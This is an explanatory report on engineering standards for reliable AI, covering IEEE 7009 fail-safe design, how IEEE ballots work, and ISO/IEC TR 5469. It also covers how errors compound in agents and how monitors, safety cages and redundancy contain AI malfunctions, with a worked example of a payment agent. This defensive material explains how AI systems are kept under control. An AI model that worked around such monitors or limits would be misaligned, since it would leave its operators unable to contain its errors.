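# Standards for reliable reasoning in AI systems: what IEEE and other bodies have published

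## What the standards mean by reliable reasoning

Standards for reliable reasoning in AI systems are technical documents in which engineering bodies set out how a system should draw accurate inferences, avoid errors, and prevent malfunctions or keep them from doing harm. Many of these documents come from IEEE, an engineering association whose list of AI standards and projects had more than a hundred entries in January 2026. No single entry appears to cover all three aims, based on titles and one-sentence scopes. For example, IEEE 7009 covers the fail-safe design of autonomous machines, IEEE 3129 the robustness of image recognition, IEEE 3168 the robustness of language-processing services, and IEEE 2841 the evaluation of deep learning algorithms.

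The list omits some newer projects. The most relevant is IEEE P8000.1, a method for assessing the trustworthiness of AI systems. Its criteria cover robustness and safety as well as social and ethical properties. It is still a draft, and the working group approved the first version only in April 2026.

A few organizations publish most of the relevant documents. IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is an organization of technology professionals whose Standards Association (IEEE SA) develops standards by consensus in an open process. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, have national standards bodies as members and write their information-technology standards in a joint committee. ITU, the International Telecommunication Union, is the United Nations agency for telecommunications and calls its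 standards "Recommendations". NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is part of the US Department of Commerce and publishes voluntary guidance on AI. CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and for electrotechnical standardization, write standards for the European market and sometimes adopt international ones, as they did with ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022).

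### Reliability, robustness and failing safe

Engineers use "reliable" more strictly than people do in everyday speech. The usual reference is the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 5723, *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (2022). Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes its definition, under which something is reliable if it can do what is required of it "without failure" over a stated period and in stated conditions. The comment also quotes NIST's definition of robustness, which NIST adapted from the same vocabulary, as the ability of a system to maintain its level of performance in a variety of circumstances.

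A claim of reliability must therefore specify what the system has to do, for how long, and under which conditions. Robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance when those conditions change. An image classifier may be reliable on sharp daylight photographs but not robust, because it loses much of its accuracy in fog. A system that performs equally poorly in all weather is undesirable, but it technically meets the definition of robustness because its level of performance stays the same.

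The ISO/IEC vocabulary defines accuracy separately, as the closeness of results to the true or accepted values. It has two entries for reliability because the committee kept more than one definition where different technical domains needed them. The British Standards Institution's catalogue listed the vocabulary as current but under review in July 2026, so the wording may change.

The characteristics in the vocabulary range from accountability to usability, but none is specifically about reasoning. The missing property could be called reasoning reliability, meaning how dependably a system reaches correct conclusions by sound steps and detects when it has not. The steps matter because a system that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning will probably fail on the next variant of the problem.

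A fail-safe system is designed so that a failure leads to a state that does little or no harm. The classic example is a railway signal that turns red when it loses power. Fail-safe design does not make failures rarer, so a machine can be both fail-safe and unreliable. A harmless state is also easier to find for a railway signal than for software that is moving money between two accounts, because stopping halfway through the transfer may do harm.

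### Two senses of "inference"

Inference ordinarily means drawing a conclusion from premises, but in AI engineering it usually means running a trained model to get an output, as opposed to training it. A model that labels a photograph "cat" has performed inference in the engineering sense, whether or not the label is right or the model reasoned to reach it.

Anyone who searches the catalogues by title needs to check which sense of "inference" a standard uses. IEEE 3549-2026 covers "Inference Optimization Systems of Large Language Models" (large language models are the text-generating models behind chatbots). According to its catalogue entry (IEEE, 2026), the standard specifies a system architecture, functional requirements, performance metrics and evaluation methods for such systems. The Large Language Model Computational Optimization Working Group wrote it, and the group's name makes clear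 that the subject is the computing system that runs the model. The public scope does not list the metrics, but in this branch of engineering they are typically speed, delay and memory use. Some may also measure accuracy, because compressing a model to make it faster can change its answers. Those metrics would check whether optimization has degraded the output, not whether conclusions follow from premises.

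Other entries on the IEEE list need to be read with the same care. IEEE 2941.2 specifies programming interfaces for "inference engines", which are again software for running models. The scope of project P2807.4, on knowledge graphs for science, includes "knowledge inference", which is much closer to the ordinary sense of inference. The scope of IEEE 1232, from 2010, includes a "diagnostic reasoner", but the standard specifies that component's interfaces within automatic test equipment.

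### Why agents are harder than narrow models

A narrow model does one bounded task, such as labelling images, and takes no actions of its own. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, choosing actions and using tools with little supervision. ISO/IEC 22989 has separate clauses on narrow AI and on agents. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of some 1,500 papers on agents that carry out long tasks, further separates the model that chooses the next action from the "harness", the surrounding software that runs tools, stores memory and retries failed steps. The same model completes longer tasks in a better harness, so testing the model alone leaves out part of what makes the system reliable.

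The basic difficulty is that small error rates compound over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and errors are independent and never corrected, it has about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of completing a 20-step task without a mistake. Over 100 steps, the chance drops to 37%. To get 99% of the 20-step runs right, the error rate per step would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 2,000.

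By the same arithmetic, a narrow model that labels 20 photographs has an 82% chance of getting them all right. But a wrong label on the fourth photograph doesn't affect the other 19, whereas an agent that misreads a file at step four may build on that misreading in steps five to 20. This is also why a robustness test designed for a narrow model works poorly on an agent. The tester controls the narrow model's inputs, but much of what an agent works from at step 12 is its own earlier output.

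*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) gives the general formula. If each step is correct with probability *p*, the chance of completing *t* steps without an error is *p* to the power of *t*, and the chance of success falls to *s* after about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. An agent with 99% accuracy per step has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error, while one with 99.9% accuracy has the same chance of completing 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show on an ordinary benchmark, therefore lets the agent complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate.

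Both assumptions behind the formula are false for real agents, and relaxing them changes the result in different ways.

If a check finds and repairs half of all errors at each step, the effective error rate drops from 1% to 0.5%, and the chance of a correct 20-step run rises from 82% to 90%. But if the same check also overturns one correct step in 100, the chance falls to 74%, which is worse than having no check. The benefit therefore depends on the quality of the check, and Chen and colleagues report that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside information. A program that fails its tests gives an agent something to correct against, while rereading its own argument often does not.

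Correlation between errors can change the share of flawless runs even when the average error rate stays the same. At an average of 1% per step, the share of flawless 20-step runs can be anywhere from 80%, if no run contains more than one error, to 99%, if all the errors fall in the same 1% of runs. Clustering leaves more runs free of errors but concentrates the errors in the rest. The studies that Chen and colleagues review suggest that errors do cluster. In one of them, language models ran a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong and rarely recovered. The survey therefore treats independent compounding as a useful baseline rather than a law.

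Sinha and colleagues tested one cause of clustering. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers, supplied one word per turn, and asked for a running total, so the task needed no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns even the best model in this part of the study had made an error in more than half of its runs. With a constant 99% accuracy per step, that would have taken far longer. The researchers then planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns and found that accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of planted errors rose. Larger models had the same weakness, but models trained to reason at length before answering did not, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

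When one error makes later errors more likely, the chance of a flawless run doesn't change, because a flawless run has no first error. But the model becomes less able to recover from mistakes, and long tasks depend on recovery. The experiment is artificial, as its designers acknowledge, and the models date from 2025, but it does show that high accuracy scores can hide large differences between models. In a single turn, GPT-5 could carry out 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. By the simple formula, that is roughly one error in 10,000 steps against one in 2,000, so both would score practically 100% on a benchmark of single questions.

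### How much weight each kind of document carries

IEEE documents with similar numbers can differ greatly in how binding they are. IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual* distinguishes several kinds. A standard in the strict sense contains mandatory, or normative, requirements, characteristically written with "shall", and anyone who claims to conform must meet them. A recommended practice presents the procedures that IEEE prefers, normally with "should". A guide suggests alternative approaches to good practice without clearly recommending one, and uses "may", which the manual equates with "is permitted to". A company that departs from a "shall" in IEEE 7009 therefore cannot claim to conform to it, but it can depart from the advice in IEEE 2841, a recommended practice, without breaching a requirement. Even the strictest standard contains some informative text that is not binding, such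 as its introduction and most of its notes.

ISO and IEC also publish different grades of document. The trustworthiness vocabulary is a technical specification, not a full International Standard. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a technical report that describes risk factors and available methods.

An open IEEE project has a number that begins with P and an approved project authorization request (PAR), which fixes its scope. In February 2026, for example, IEEE approved project P3953, on the safe and reliable deployment of conversational applications built on language models. The scope is a statement of intent, and the content can change at every stage up to the vote and the board's final approval. Under the manual, each draft must carry a notice that it is unapproved, subject to change and not for use in claims of conformity. The catalogue entry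 for IEEE 3549-2026 can mislead because its title still includes "Approved Draft Standard", although the board approved the text on 4 June 2026 and its status is active.

White papers do not have the authority of a standard, even when a standards project number appears on the cover. Cortês, Liddle and colleagues (2024) wrote *AI Horizon Scanning* as members of the working group for IEEE P3395, a project on safeguards, controls and preventive techniques for AI models. The paper covers accountability, privacy, misuse and the danger of cascading failures in infrastructure, with the faulty CrowdStrike software update of July 2024 as an example. It carries a disclaimer that it is "NOT AN IEEE STANDARD" and that it gives its authors' views, which are not necessarily those of IEEE. Citing it as "IEEE P3395" would misrepresent the opinions of ten volunteers as a requirement.

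White papers can still be useful for their concepts. IEEE's *A Landscape for the Development of Dependable Machines*, which came out of project P2851, treats dependability as a combination of reliability, safety, security and predictable timing, which many standards handle separately. Journal articles and preprints by working-group members have a similar standing, since people can conform only to the text that the board approved. These articles are often the only free account of what a standard contains and why its drafters chose one provision over another, because the standards themselves are frequently for sale.

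## How an IEEE standard is drafted: IEEE 7009 from 2017 to 2024

IEEE 7009, the *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, is free to download, and the people who wrote it left an unusually full record of how they did so. According to IEEE SA's catalogue entry (2024), the association approved the project on 15 June 2017, approved the finished text on 20 May 2024 and published it on 5 July 2024. With the ballot dates, which the group's chair gives in a separate paper, the seven years divide like this:

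| Stage | Dates | Length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drafting | June 2017 to November 2023 | about 6 years 5 months |
| Ballot | November 2023 to March 2024 | about 4 months |
| Review and board vote | March to 20 May 2024 | about 2 months |
| Editing and publication | 20 May to 5 July 2024 | 46 days |

Drafting took about nine-tenths of the time.

### Opening the project

In 2016 IEEE launched a Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems, which led to P7009 among other projects. *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2021) describes the problem as the drafters saw it. Autonomous machines work in environments that change unpredictably, and they fail because parts wear out, because the environment puts stress on them, or because their internal model of that environment is inadequate. Of these causes, an inadequate model is the closest to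 a fault of reasoning.

A group that wants to write a standard has six months from its first meeting to submit a project authorization request, or twelve if its parent committee agrees. The New Standards Committee (NesCom) then reviews the request and advises the Standards Board, which oversees IEEE's standards work and decides whether to approve it. IEEE SA's project request (2017) for P7009 was submitted on 5 May, and the Board made its decision six weeks later.

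Approval at this stage requires little. IEEE SA asks NesCom mainly to check that the form is complete, and the board can pass all of NesCom's recommendations together in a "consent agenda" unless a member asks to discuss an item separately. The consent agenda for a 90-minute online meeting on 10 September 2025 had 33 extensions and dozens of new projects (IEEE SA, 2025). Its items included a framework for agentic AI and specifications for poultry-industry platforms. An IEEE project number therefore shows that a group wants to write a standard and has filled in the form properly, but it is little evidence of the idea's quality.

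An authorization lasts four years. A committee that needs longer must request an extension, or IEEE may withdraw the project. P7009's original authorization ran to 31 December 2021, almost two years before the ballot opened, so the board must have extended it at least once.

### Who writes the draft

IEEE runs two kinds of project. In an individual project, people take part based on their own qualifications and experience, and only the officers have to be members of IEEE SA. In an entity project, the members are organizations, such as companies, government agencies and universities, and each appoints a representative who may act on its instructions. Under IEEE SA's *Standards Board Bylaws*, only organizations that belong to IEEE SA can vote in the working group. Others may observe, and may speak if the chair allows it, but they do not receive drafts. An entity project can continue with as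 few as three voting organizations.

P7009 appears to have been an individual project, because its chair describes the drafters as volunteers and says any interested party can join. P8000, the project on assessing the trustworthiness of AI systems, comes under IEEE's governance board for entity projects, so its voting members are presumably organizations.

Danit Gal, the first chair of P7009, and Kenneth Wallace, the last, wrote the 2021 paper with six others. The affiliations on the paper are mostly academic (Maynooth, Manchester, Johannesburg and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence), but they also include Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the company Vega Systems. No large AI developer is listed, although the eight co-authors may be only a small part of the working group.

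### The evidence base

From December 2022 the group kept a formal list of published literature to help its members review drafts before the ballot. Wallace's *A Brief Introduction To The Evidence Base* counts 505 sources in version 2.1. Of these, 365 (72%) are systematic reviews, which pull together the results of earlier research, and 70 (14%) are empirical studies. The rest are 44 standards, 20 summaries and 6 sources of operational information.

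The list grew from 263 sources in December 2022 to 322 in June 2023, the last version before the ballot, and 467 in July 2024. These figures overstate how many sources the drafters had, because the July 2024 version (2.0) added a second list that the group was compiling for a planned extension of the standard. Version 2.1 then added some sources, mainly studies, that had been available to the group all along but were missing from earlier versions. The 72% therefore describes the merged list, and the share may have been different for the literature behind IEEE 7009 itself.

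Wallace also published the search terms, including 40 for IEEE 7009. Most of these are word stems, and they include "error", "fail", "robust", "detect" and "recover". None is for reasoning, inference or language models. The closest are "decisi", "predict" and "lear", the last of which would pick up research on machine learning. One would expect such a list from people who worried much more about machines breaking down and doing harm than about machines drawing the wrong conclusion from good information.

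Wallace warns that the queries were a starting point and did not limit the group's searches, so the drafters may have read work on reasoning that no search term would have found. Wallace also warns that a source's presence on the list does not show that it influenced the text. The search terms are decent evidence of what the group had in mind and weaker evidence of what its members read, but what they decided can be found only in the standard.

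### The ballot

A finished draft goes to a balloting group, which IEEE forms separately for each standard. IEEE invites everyone who has registered an interest in the project and keeps the invitation open for at least 15 days. IEEE SA members can join, as can anyone else who pays a fee for that ballot. Balloters classify themselves, for instance as producers, users or people with a general interest, and no class may make up more than a third of the group. A balloting group made up of individuals should have at least ten members.

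The first round of voting lasts at least 30 days. For the draft to pass:

- at least 75% of the group must return a ballot;
- abstentions must make up less than 30% of the returned ballots;
- at least 75% of those who vote for or against must vote for it.

Someone who votes against the draft has to submit a comment, or the vote does not count in the approval rate.

A draft can meet these thresholds, and therefore IEEE's definition of consensus, with yes votes from 40% of the balloting group. In a group of 100 people, 75 ballots are enough. If 22 of those are abstentions, 53 votes are left, and the draft passes with 40 of them. I would not assume that many standards pass so narrowly.

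Answering comments is the slow part of a ballot. The working group, or a subgroup of it, must accept, revise or reject each comment and explain every revision or rejection. Balloters who vote against the draft should propose wording that would change their minds. The working group then sends the balloters any substantive changes, along with each unresolved objection, the objector's name and the reply. The balloters have at least 10 days to review this material and can change their votes.

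Once a draft has 75% approval, new comments may deal only with changed passages, passages affected by the changes, and points still in dispute. This stops balloters from reopening the whole text in every round. It also means a determined minority can delay a standard but not block it. If the working group cannot settle an objection in reasonable time, the committee should send the draft on anyway, because IEEE SA says it has "an obligation to the majority" to publish quickly.

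For 60 days from the start of the ballot, any outsider may also buy the draft and send in comments. The working group must consider these comments and reply, but the commenters have no vote.

### Approval, publication and expiry

The draft next goes to the Standards Review Committee (RevCom), which advises the Standards Board. Board approval requires the votes of at least 75% of the members present. IEEE SA (2024) lists RevCom's recommendation to approve Draft 1.1 of P7009, and the board approved the draft on 20 May 2024.

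RevCom's review is largely procedural. RevCom checks whether the title fits the authorized scope, the balloting group was balanced, and every comment received an answer. Anyone directly affected by a standard can appeal a breach of procedure, but IEEE SA hears no appeals on technical decisions, which remain with the responsible committee. Board approval is therefore good evidence that the drafters followed the rules and reached consensus, but the technical soundness of the text depends much more on who drafted it and who voted on it.

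IEEE standards stay active for ten years. Under IEEE SA's rules, the board will consider moving IEEE 7009 to inactive status at the start of 2035 unless the committee revises it first. A revision goes through the same stages as a new standard. If it took as long as the original, work would have to begin in 2027 to finish in 2034.

Committees should start earlier if part of a standard becomes obsolete, and they can make a limited addition through an amendment. Wallace describes the planned extension of IEEE 7009 as work in progress. Its search terms, such as "near miss" and "root cause analysis", suggest it will cover learning from accidents. However, the catalogue entry shows no active project for the group.

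### P2817, a project that ran over

P2817 is a guide to verifying autonomous systems, which means checking that they meet their specifications. According to IEEE SA's *IEEE Draft Guide for Verification of Autonomous Systems*, it will help users put together a verification process that suits their system and resources. Its scope includes writing specifications, managing faults, checking a system while it runs, and producing evidence for certification.

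The scope describes systems that make decisions at runtime, often without human intervention. That would fit a software agent as well as a robot, but the working group belongs to IEEE's Robotics and Automation Society, and the scope does not mention language models.

The board approved a modified authorization for the project in September 2024, and NesCom later recommended extending it to 31 December 2026. In *IEEE guide for verification of autonomous systems*, Arab, Ferraro and colleagues (2026) expected publication this year. They also explain why such systems are hard to verify fully, and this difficulty probably accounts for some of the delay. In June, Redfield, Mullins and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Verification of Autonomous Systems* that the draft was "approaching completion" after six years.

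At the end of August 2026, IEEE still listed P2817 as an active project. Drafts are due at least 50 days before the board's last quarterly meeting of the year, so on the ordinary timetable the group needs to submit by 11 November to get a decision in 2026.

### How ISO/IEC and NIST do it

At ISO and IEC, national standards bodies cast the votes. A project starts with a proposal, such as ISO/IEC's *Reliability assessment of AI systems* (2024), which proposes a technical specification. The joint committee on AI circulated it on 29 October 2024, and voting closed on 27 January 2025. Experts turn an accepted proposal into a working draft, which then becomes a committee draft. A full International Standard also needs an enquiry draft, on which the national bodies vote. Proposers choose a track of 18, 24 or 36 months, and the plan for the reliability project ran to May 2027. A stage can be repeated,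 and ISO's *Guidelines for the development of verification procedures for autonomous navigation systems*, for ships, reached a second committee draft. The ISO/IEC tracks are shorter than the seven years IEEE 7009 took, but they are targets, and P7009 also had a target of four years. The proposed reliability specification is also narrow, as it would cover estimating how long a system runs without failure and explicitly exclude whether its output is factually correct.

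NIST staff write AI guidance without a ballot. They publish a draft for anyone to read and comment on, then decide what to change. Princeton University, for example, commented on the draft of NIST AI 800-2. This process can be much quicker than getting a balloting group to agree, and readers do not have to buy the draft. But outsiders have less power, because they can only try to persuade the staff. An IEEE balloter who objects can make the working group circulate the objection and its reply to every other voter.

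### Speed and representation

The obvious complaint about IEEE's process is that it is too slow for AI. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that the length of task leading models complete with 80% success doubles about every four months. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. At that rate, task length would quadruple in the eight months between the opening of the IEEE 7009 ballot and the standard's publication. Over seven years it would double about 20 times. That is far too long an extrapolation to take literally, but a test that was difficult when such a project began would be useless by the end.

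Relaxing the voting rules would not speed up the process much, because drafting took more than six years and the time from the opening of the ballot to publication was only eight months. The need for consensus probably slowed the drafting too, since some of that time may have gone into heading off objections that would otherwise have come up in the ballot. Still, the main delay seems more likely to have come from relying on volunteers with other jobs than from the 75% threshold.

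IEEE has a format for new technologies, the trial-use standard, which expires after three years at most. The expiry limits how outdated the standard can become, but it needs the same authorization, ballot and board approval as any other standard, so it is not necessarily published sooner. P7009 was a full-use project from the start. The authorization for the new project on agentic AI runs to December 2029.

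The argument for drafting standards slowly is that companies need a fixed text to design products around and cite in contracts. This is more convincing for some standards than for others. The principle that a machine should detect its own failures and fall back to a safe state was sound in 2017 and will probably still be sound in 2035, but a standard that sets test questions or pass marks for language models could be obsolete before the board votes on it.

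The other dispute is about who gets to write the standards. Volunteers need time, and often an employer willing to pay for it, which favours large companies and funded researchers. In entity projects, organizations hold the votes. IEEE's answer is to open all standards meetings to interested parties, require participants to disclose their employer and anyone else who supports their participation, and prohibit any single interest from dominating. If one company dominates, the default remedy is to count the votes of everyone affiliated with it as one.

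These rules should work reasonably well against an open takeover by one company. They are weaker against quieter influence, because balloters choose their own interest category, and a consultant who works mostly for manufacturers might register under "general interest". They also do nothing to bring in people who never hear about the project or don't have time for it. Openness is also limited, since IEEE does not encourage journalists to attend meetings and allows only an officer to record them, solely to prepare the minutes. As a useful check, outsiders can ask IEEE SA for the list of balloters after a standard is approved. For an individual ballot, the list includes each person's name, affiliation and interest category.

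## Limiting the harm of a malfunction: IEEE 7009 and ISO/IEC TR 5469

Engineers can try to limit the harm an AI system does by making its errors rarer or by containing them, which means stopping the errors that do happen before they hurt anyone or damage anything. IEEE 7009 is about containment. So is a central part of ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report on functional safety and AI, although the report also covers testing and training.

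Functional safety is the part of a machine's overall safety that depends on its protective systems working correctly. In this field, ISO/IEC define risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Suppose a machine makes 100 dangerous errors in 10,000 actions. A better model that halves the error rate leaves 50. A monitor that catches 90% of the original errors in time leaves 10, without any change to the model. ISO/IEC therefore prefer an architecture that tolerates failures to one that relies only on improving the AI.

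The monitor's advantage depends on how well it separates dangerous actions from harmless ones. If it catches only half of the errors, it does no better than the improved model. If it stops 5% of the correct actions, it causes 495 needless stops for every 90 useful ones. A robot can pause for a few seconds with little harm, but operators who find that 85% of alarms are false will probably start to ignore them.

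### What IEEE 7009 covers

IEEE 7009 is a 45-page standard that sets out a technical baseline of methods and tools for developing, implementing and using fail-safe mechanisms. Wallace, who chairs the working group, calls it a "requirement-based framework", so it does more than give advice.

In its 2017 project request, IEEE SA said the standard was needed because an autonomous system that keeps running after a malfunction can harm its users, society and the environment. It said developers, installers and operators therefore need clear criteria for ending "unsuccessful or compromised operations" safely and consistently. Installers and operators need these criteria too because a fail-safe mechanism often depends on choices people make after the design is finished, such as who answers an alarm at night.

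In ordinary safety engineering, meeting that need involves five tasks:

1. Identify how the system can fail, whether from wear, environmental stress or an inadequate internal model.
2. Detect a failure while there is still time to act.
3. Move the system to a safe state.
4. Recover, which includes deciding who may restart the system and after what checks.
5. Keep evidence that the mechanism works, and records of what happened when it had to.

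The terms associated with IEEE 7009 fit this sequence. Besides the stems for detection and recovery, Wallace's search terms include "anomal", "inhibi", "preser", "assuran" and "ALARP" ("as low as reasonably practicable", a common test of whether a risk is acceptable). IEEE (2024) indexes the finished standard under terms such as "hazardous situations", "responsible stakeholder" and "residual risk", the risk that remains after all protective measures are in place. These terms indicate the standard's subject matter but not what any particular clause requires.

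*Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* illustrates the drafters' approach with two use cases, one from a highly regulated sector and one from a lightly regulated one. The same mechanism would receive very different scrutiny in each. In aviation, for instance, a regulator already demands evidence that a system fails safely, so a voluntary standard mainly helps the manufacturer organize it. A company that sells household robots may face no such demand before an accident. IEEE 7009 could be its only reason to record that evidence, provided the company chooses to use the standard or a customer insists on it.

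### The scale from weak to strong

In its request, IEEE SA also promised tests that would grade how safely a system fails, from weak to strong, and advice on improving systems that did badly. The scope that Wallace's group published in 2024 omits this promise, though it repeats the sentences before and after it word for word. A supplier who claims "strong" fail-safe performance under IEEE 7009 should therefore be able to point to a clause that defines the term.

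Buyers could easily miss the change, because the European catalogue StandICT still shows IEEE SA's original scope.

A single scale would have been difficult to define anyway. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) separates fail-safe, fail-degraded and fail-operational systems. Broadly, a fail-safe system gives up its function and goes to a safe state, a fail-degraded system keeps working at a reduced level, and a fail-operational system keeps working as before. A lift that stops between floors is fail-safe. Stopping is the right response for a lift, so it makes little sense to call it "weaker" than an aircraft's flight controls, which need to be fail-operational because an aircraft cannot stop in the air.

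### How ISO/IEC classify an AI component

ISO/IEC published TR 5469 in January 2024 for developers of safety-related systems, which keep machinery in a safe state or return it to one. These developers usually follow IEC 61508, the general international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems.

Machine learning fits poorly into that tradition. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, explains that safety arguments have traditionally relied on proving that a system behaves deterministically and safely across all its functions. A trained model gets its behaviour from data rather than a specification, so its developers need a different argument. ISO/IEC note that some functional safety standards forbid AI.

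TR 5469 classifies an AI component first by its role. The examples below, which are not ISO/IEC's own, all concern a delivery robot.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automated decisions possible | A network that decides when to make an emergency stop |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automated decisions | A network that diagnoses a worn brake |
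| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | A tool that generates the braking rules |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot | A tool that helps to develop a fault display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A route planner that affects how often the robot must brake |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated from it | A chatbot that takes customers' orders |

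The second classification sorts the technology by how well existing safety standards cover it. The standards are enough for Class I. For Class II, they cover part of the problem, and developers can fill the gap with additional methods. For Class III, no known set of methods is sufficient. One component can contain several classes. For example, the C++ libraries underneath a neural network may be Class I, while the deep learning model that runs on them is more likely Class II or III.

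ISO/IEC knew of no adequate way to use a Class III technology at any level from A1 to C. At level D, they consider existing risk-reduction concepts applicable to every class, and they allow a model to continue learning during operation only at this level. A large language model would probably be Class III if it controlled the robot's emergency stop, since nobody can specify its behaviour completely or test every input. The same model could take customers' orders at level D. Moving a model to a less critical role can therefore reduce risk more than improving its accuracy, as long as the model remains separate from the safety function.

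### Back-ups, limits and redundancy

TR 5469 describes three architectures for containing a component that may err. Developers can combine them, but one may be enough.

In the simplest design, a monitor switches control from the AI to a back-up when it detects danger. The back-up may be a conventional controller that performs less well but more predictably, or it may just turn off the power. The monitor can check whether an input resembles the training data, whether an output crosses a known boundary, or whether the activity inside the model looks unusual.

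Each check has weaknesses. Simple limits on inputs rarely reveal gaps in the training data when an input has many dimensions, as an image does. An output check can catch a bad decision that followed from an ordinary input, but only if someone has defined the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable outputs. The model's own confidence is a poor guide, because classifiers "often fail silently by providing incorrect but confident outputs". If the monitor also uses AI, its designers have to show that it is independent enough of the model it checks.

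ISO/IEC call the architecture with limits a "safety cage". A conventional program calculates which actions are acceptable and restricts the AI to them. Limits that are too strict make the AI reproduce the program's behaviour, so using AI has no benefit, while limits that are too loose let dangerous actions through.

A redundant system runs several models and compares or combines their answers. With three models that each err independently on 1% of inputs, a majority vote is wrong about 0.03% of the time. But if all three err together on one input in 1,000, the error rate rises to about 0.12%. ISO/IEC therefore recommend diversity, such as separate development teams, different training data and different labelling rules. Copies of one model add much less protection because they tend to make the same mistakes.

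None of this gives an absolute guarantee. ISO/IEC TR 5469 accepts that developers will often have to estimate a maximum error rate statistically. If a system completes about 3,000 independent trials without an error, developers can claim with 95% confidence that its error rate is below one in 1,000, but only under conditions similar to those in the trials. The technical report suggests testing rare but severe events more often than they occur in real life, in proportion to their risk.

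Research on robots provides some evidence that runtime monitoring works. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic arm for capturing space debris, with 20 formal requirements on matters such as avoiding collisions and applying the right force. Monitors detected faults that the researchers injected, and physical tests exposed problems with requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation. Because injected faults are known in advance, the detection results are encouraging only for faults that engineers can anticipate.

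### A delivery robot that can stop

A delivery robot might be travelling along a pavement at 1.5 metres per second when glare from low sun obscures its camera's view. Its vision model classifies the path as clear, although a child is standing ahead. A separate program that contains no AI uses a laser sensor to measure the distance to the child, and overrides the vision model if the robot gets too close.

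The program needs a threshold for "too close". A robot moving at speed *v*, with reaction time *t* and braking deceleration *a*, needs a distance of *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. At 1.5 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 1.5 metres per second squared, that is 1.05 metres. At twice the speed it is 3.6 metres. The supervisor can therefore allow a higher speed when the path is clear for a long way and enforce a lower one near people.

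This is a simple version of what TR 5469 recommends for machines that do not respond instantly. A set of safe states is useful only if the controller can keep the machine inside it. Control theorists use "barrier functions" to calculate such sets. Here the stopping formula gives one, because the robot can brake before it hits a stationary obstacle as long as the free distance does not fall below the stopping distance.

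After the robot stops, a remote operator checks the camera, then either cleans it or sends someone to collect the robot, and keeps the sensor log. Each of the five tasks of fail-safe design has a clear counterpart in this example.

Stopping is not always safe, because a robot that stops on a level crossing may cause a worse accident than the one it avoided. Under ISO/IEC TR 5469, the detection decision should ensure that the machine can still reach a safe state without passing through a dangerous one. Before entering the crossing, the robot should therefore check that it can get all the way across.

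Some machines can fail safely only if parts of them keep working. Farrell and colleagues describe a drone that inspects underground mines, where there is no GPS and the signal can drop out. After a failure, the drone needs working navigation to retrace its path and land, because cutting the power in flight would be the wrong response.

### A software agent that has already paid

An agent that handles a company's supplier invoices might misread a €4,800 invoice as €48,000, send the payment, and then delete the invoice file, mistaking it for a duplicate. Stopping the agent at that point would prevent further mistakes, but it would not bring back the money or the file.

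Detection may fail even earlier. The invoice was in a normal format, the supplier was genuine, and the bank accepted the payment. An input monitor would detect nothing unusual, and the agent may express complete confidence in the amount. Finding the error requires checking the amount against a source outside the agent, such as the original purchase order.

| Task | Delivery robot | Payment agent | Does the method carry over? |
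| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identify failures | Blinded camera, worn brake | Misread or forged invoice, wrong account | Yes, although the list is harder to complete |
| Detect them | Two sensors disagree | Every operation succeeds | Only with an independent record to check against |
| Reach a safe state | Stand still | None after the money has gone | Only before the irreversible step |
| Recover | Inspect and restart | Ask for a refund, restore the file | Only with the supplier's help or a back-up copy |
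| Keep evidence | Sensor and braking logs | Log of inputs, actions and approvals | Yes |

The safety cage is the method that applies best to an agent. A conventional program outside the agent's control can cap the size of a payment, restrict payments to known accounts, and require a person to approve anything unusual. A €10,000 cap would have blocked the €48,000 payment.

A supervisor that checks only one action at a time can miss an accumulating loss. An agent that makes 40 payments a day, capped at €10,000 each, could still send out €400,000, so the company also needs a daily limit. TR 5469 makes a related point about monitoring inputs, where the pattern over time matters as well as each value. Restrictions can also make the agent less useful. If a person has to approve every payment, the agent mostly just fills in forms.

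The designer can also create a safe state where none exists. If the program holds each payment for 24 hours, the company can cancel a mistaken one during that time. If "delete" moves a file to a store that the agent cannot empty, the company can restore it. These measures only allow more time to catch an error, and someone or something still has to notice it before that time runs out. They also cannot cover every action. For example, a company cannot recall an email once the recipient has read it.

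Redundancy carries over only partly to AI models. A second model that reads the same invoice may catch a misplaced decimal point. But if a fraudster has forged the invoice, both models may read the false amount correctly and approve the payment. Comparing the invoice with a purchase order from another database is a better check than adding a third or fourth model.

Barrier functions are probably the hardest part to transfer. An engineer can write an equation for how a robot slows when it brakes, but no comparable equation predicts how a supplier, a bank and a tax office will respond to a sequence of actions. For an agent with broad permissions, nobody can calculate all the states from which recovery is still possible. Narrow permissions make the problem manageable but limit what the agent can do.

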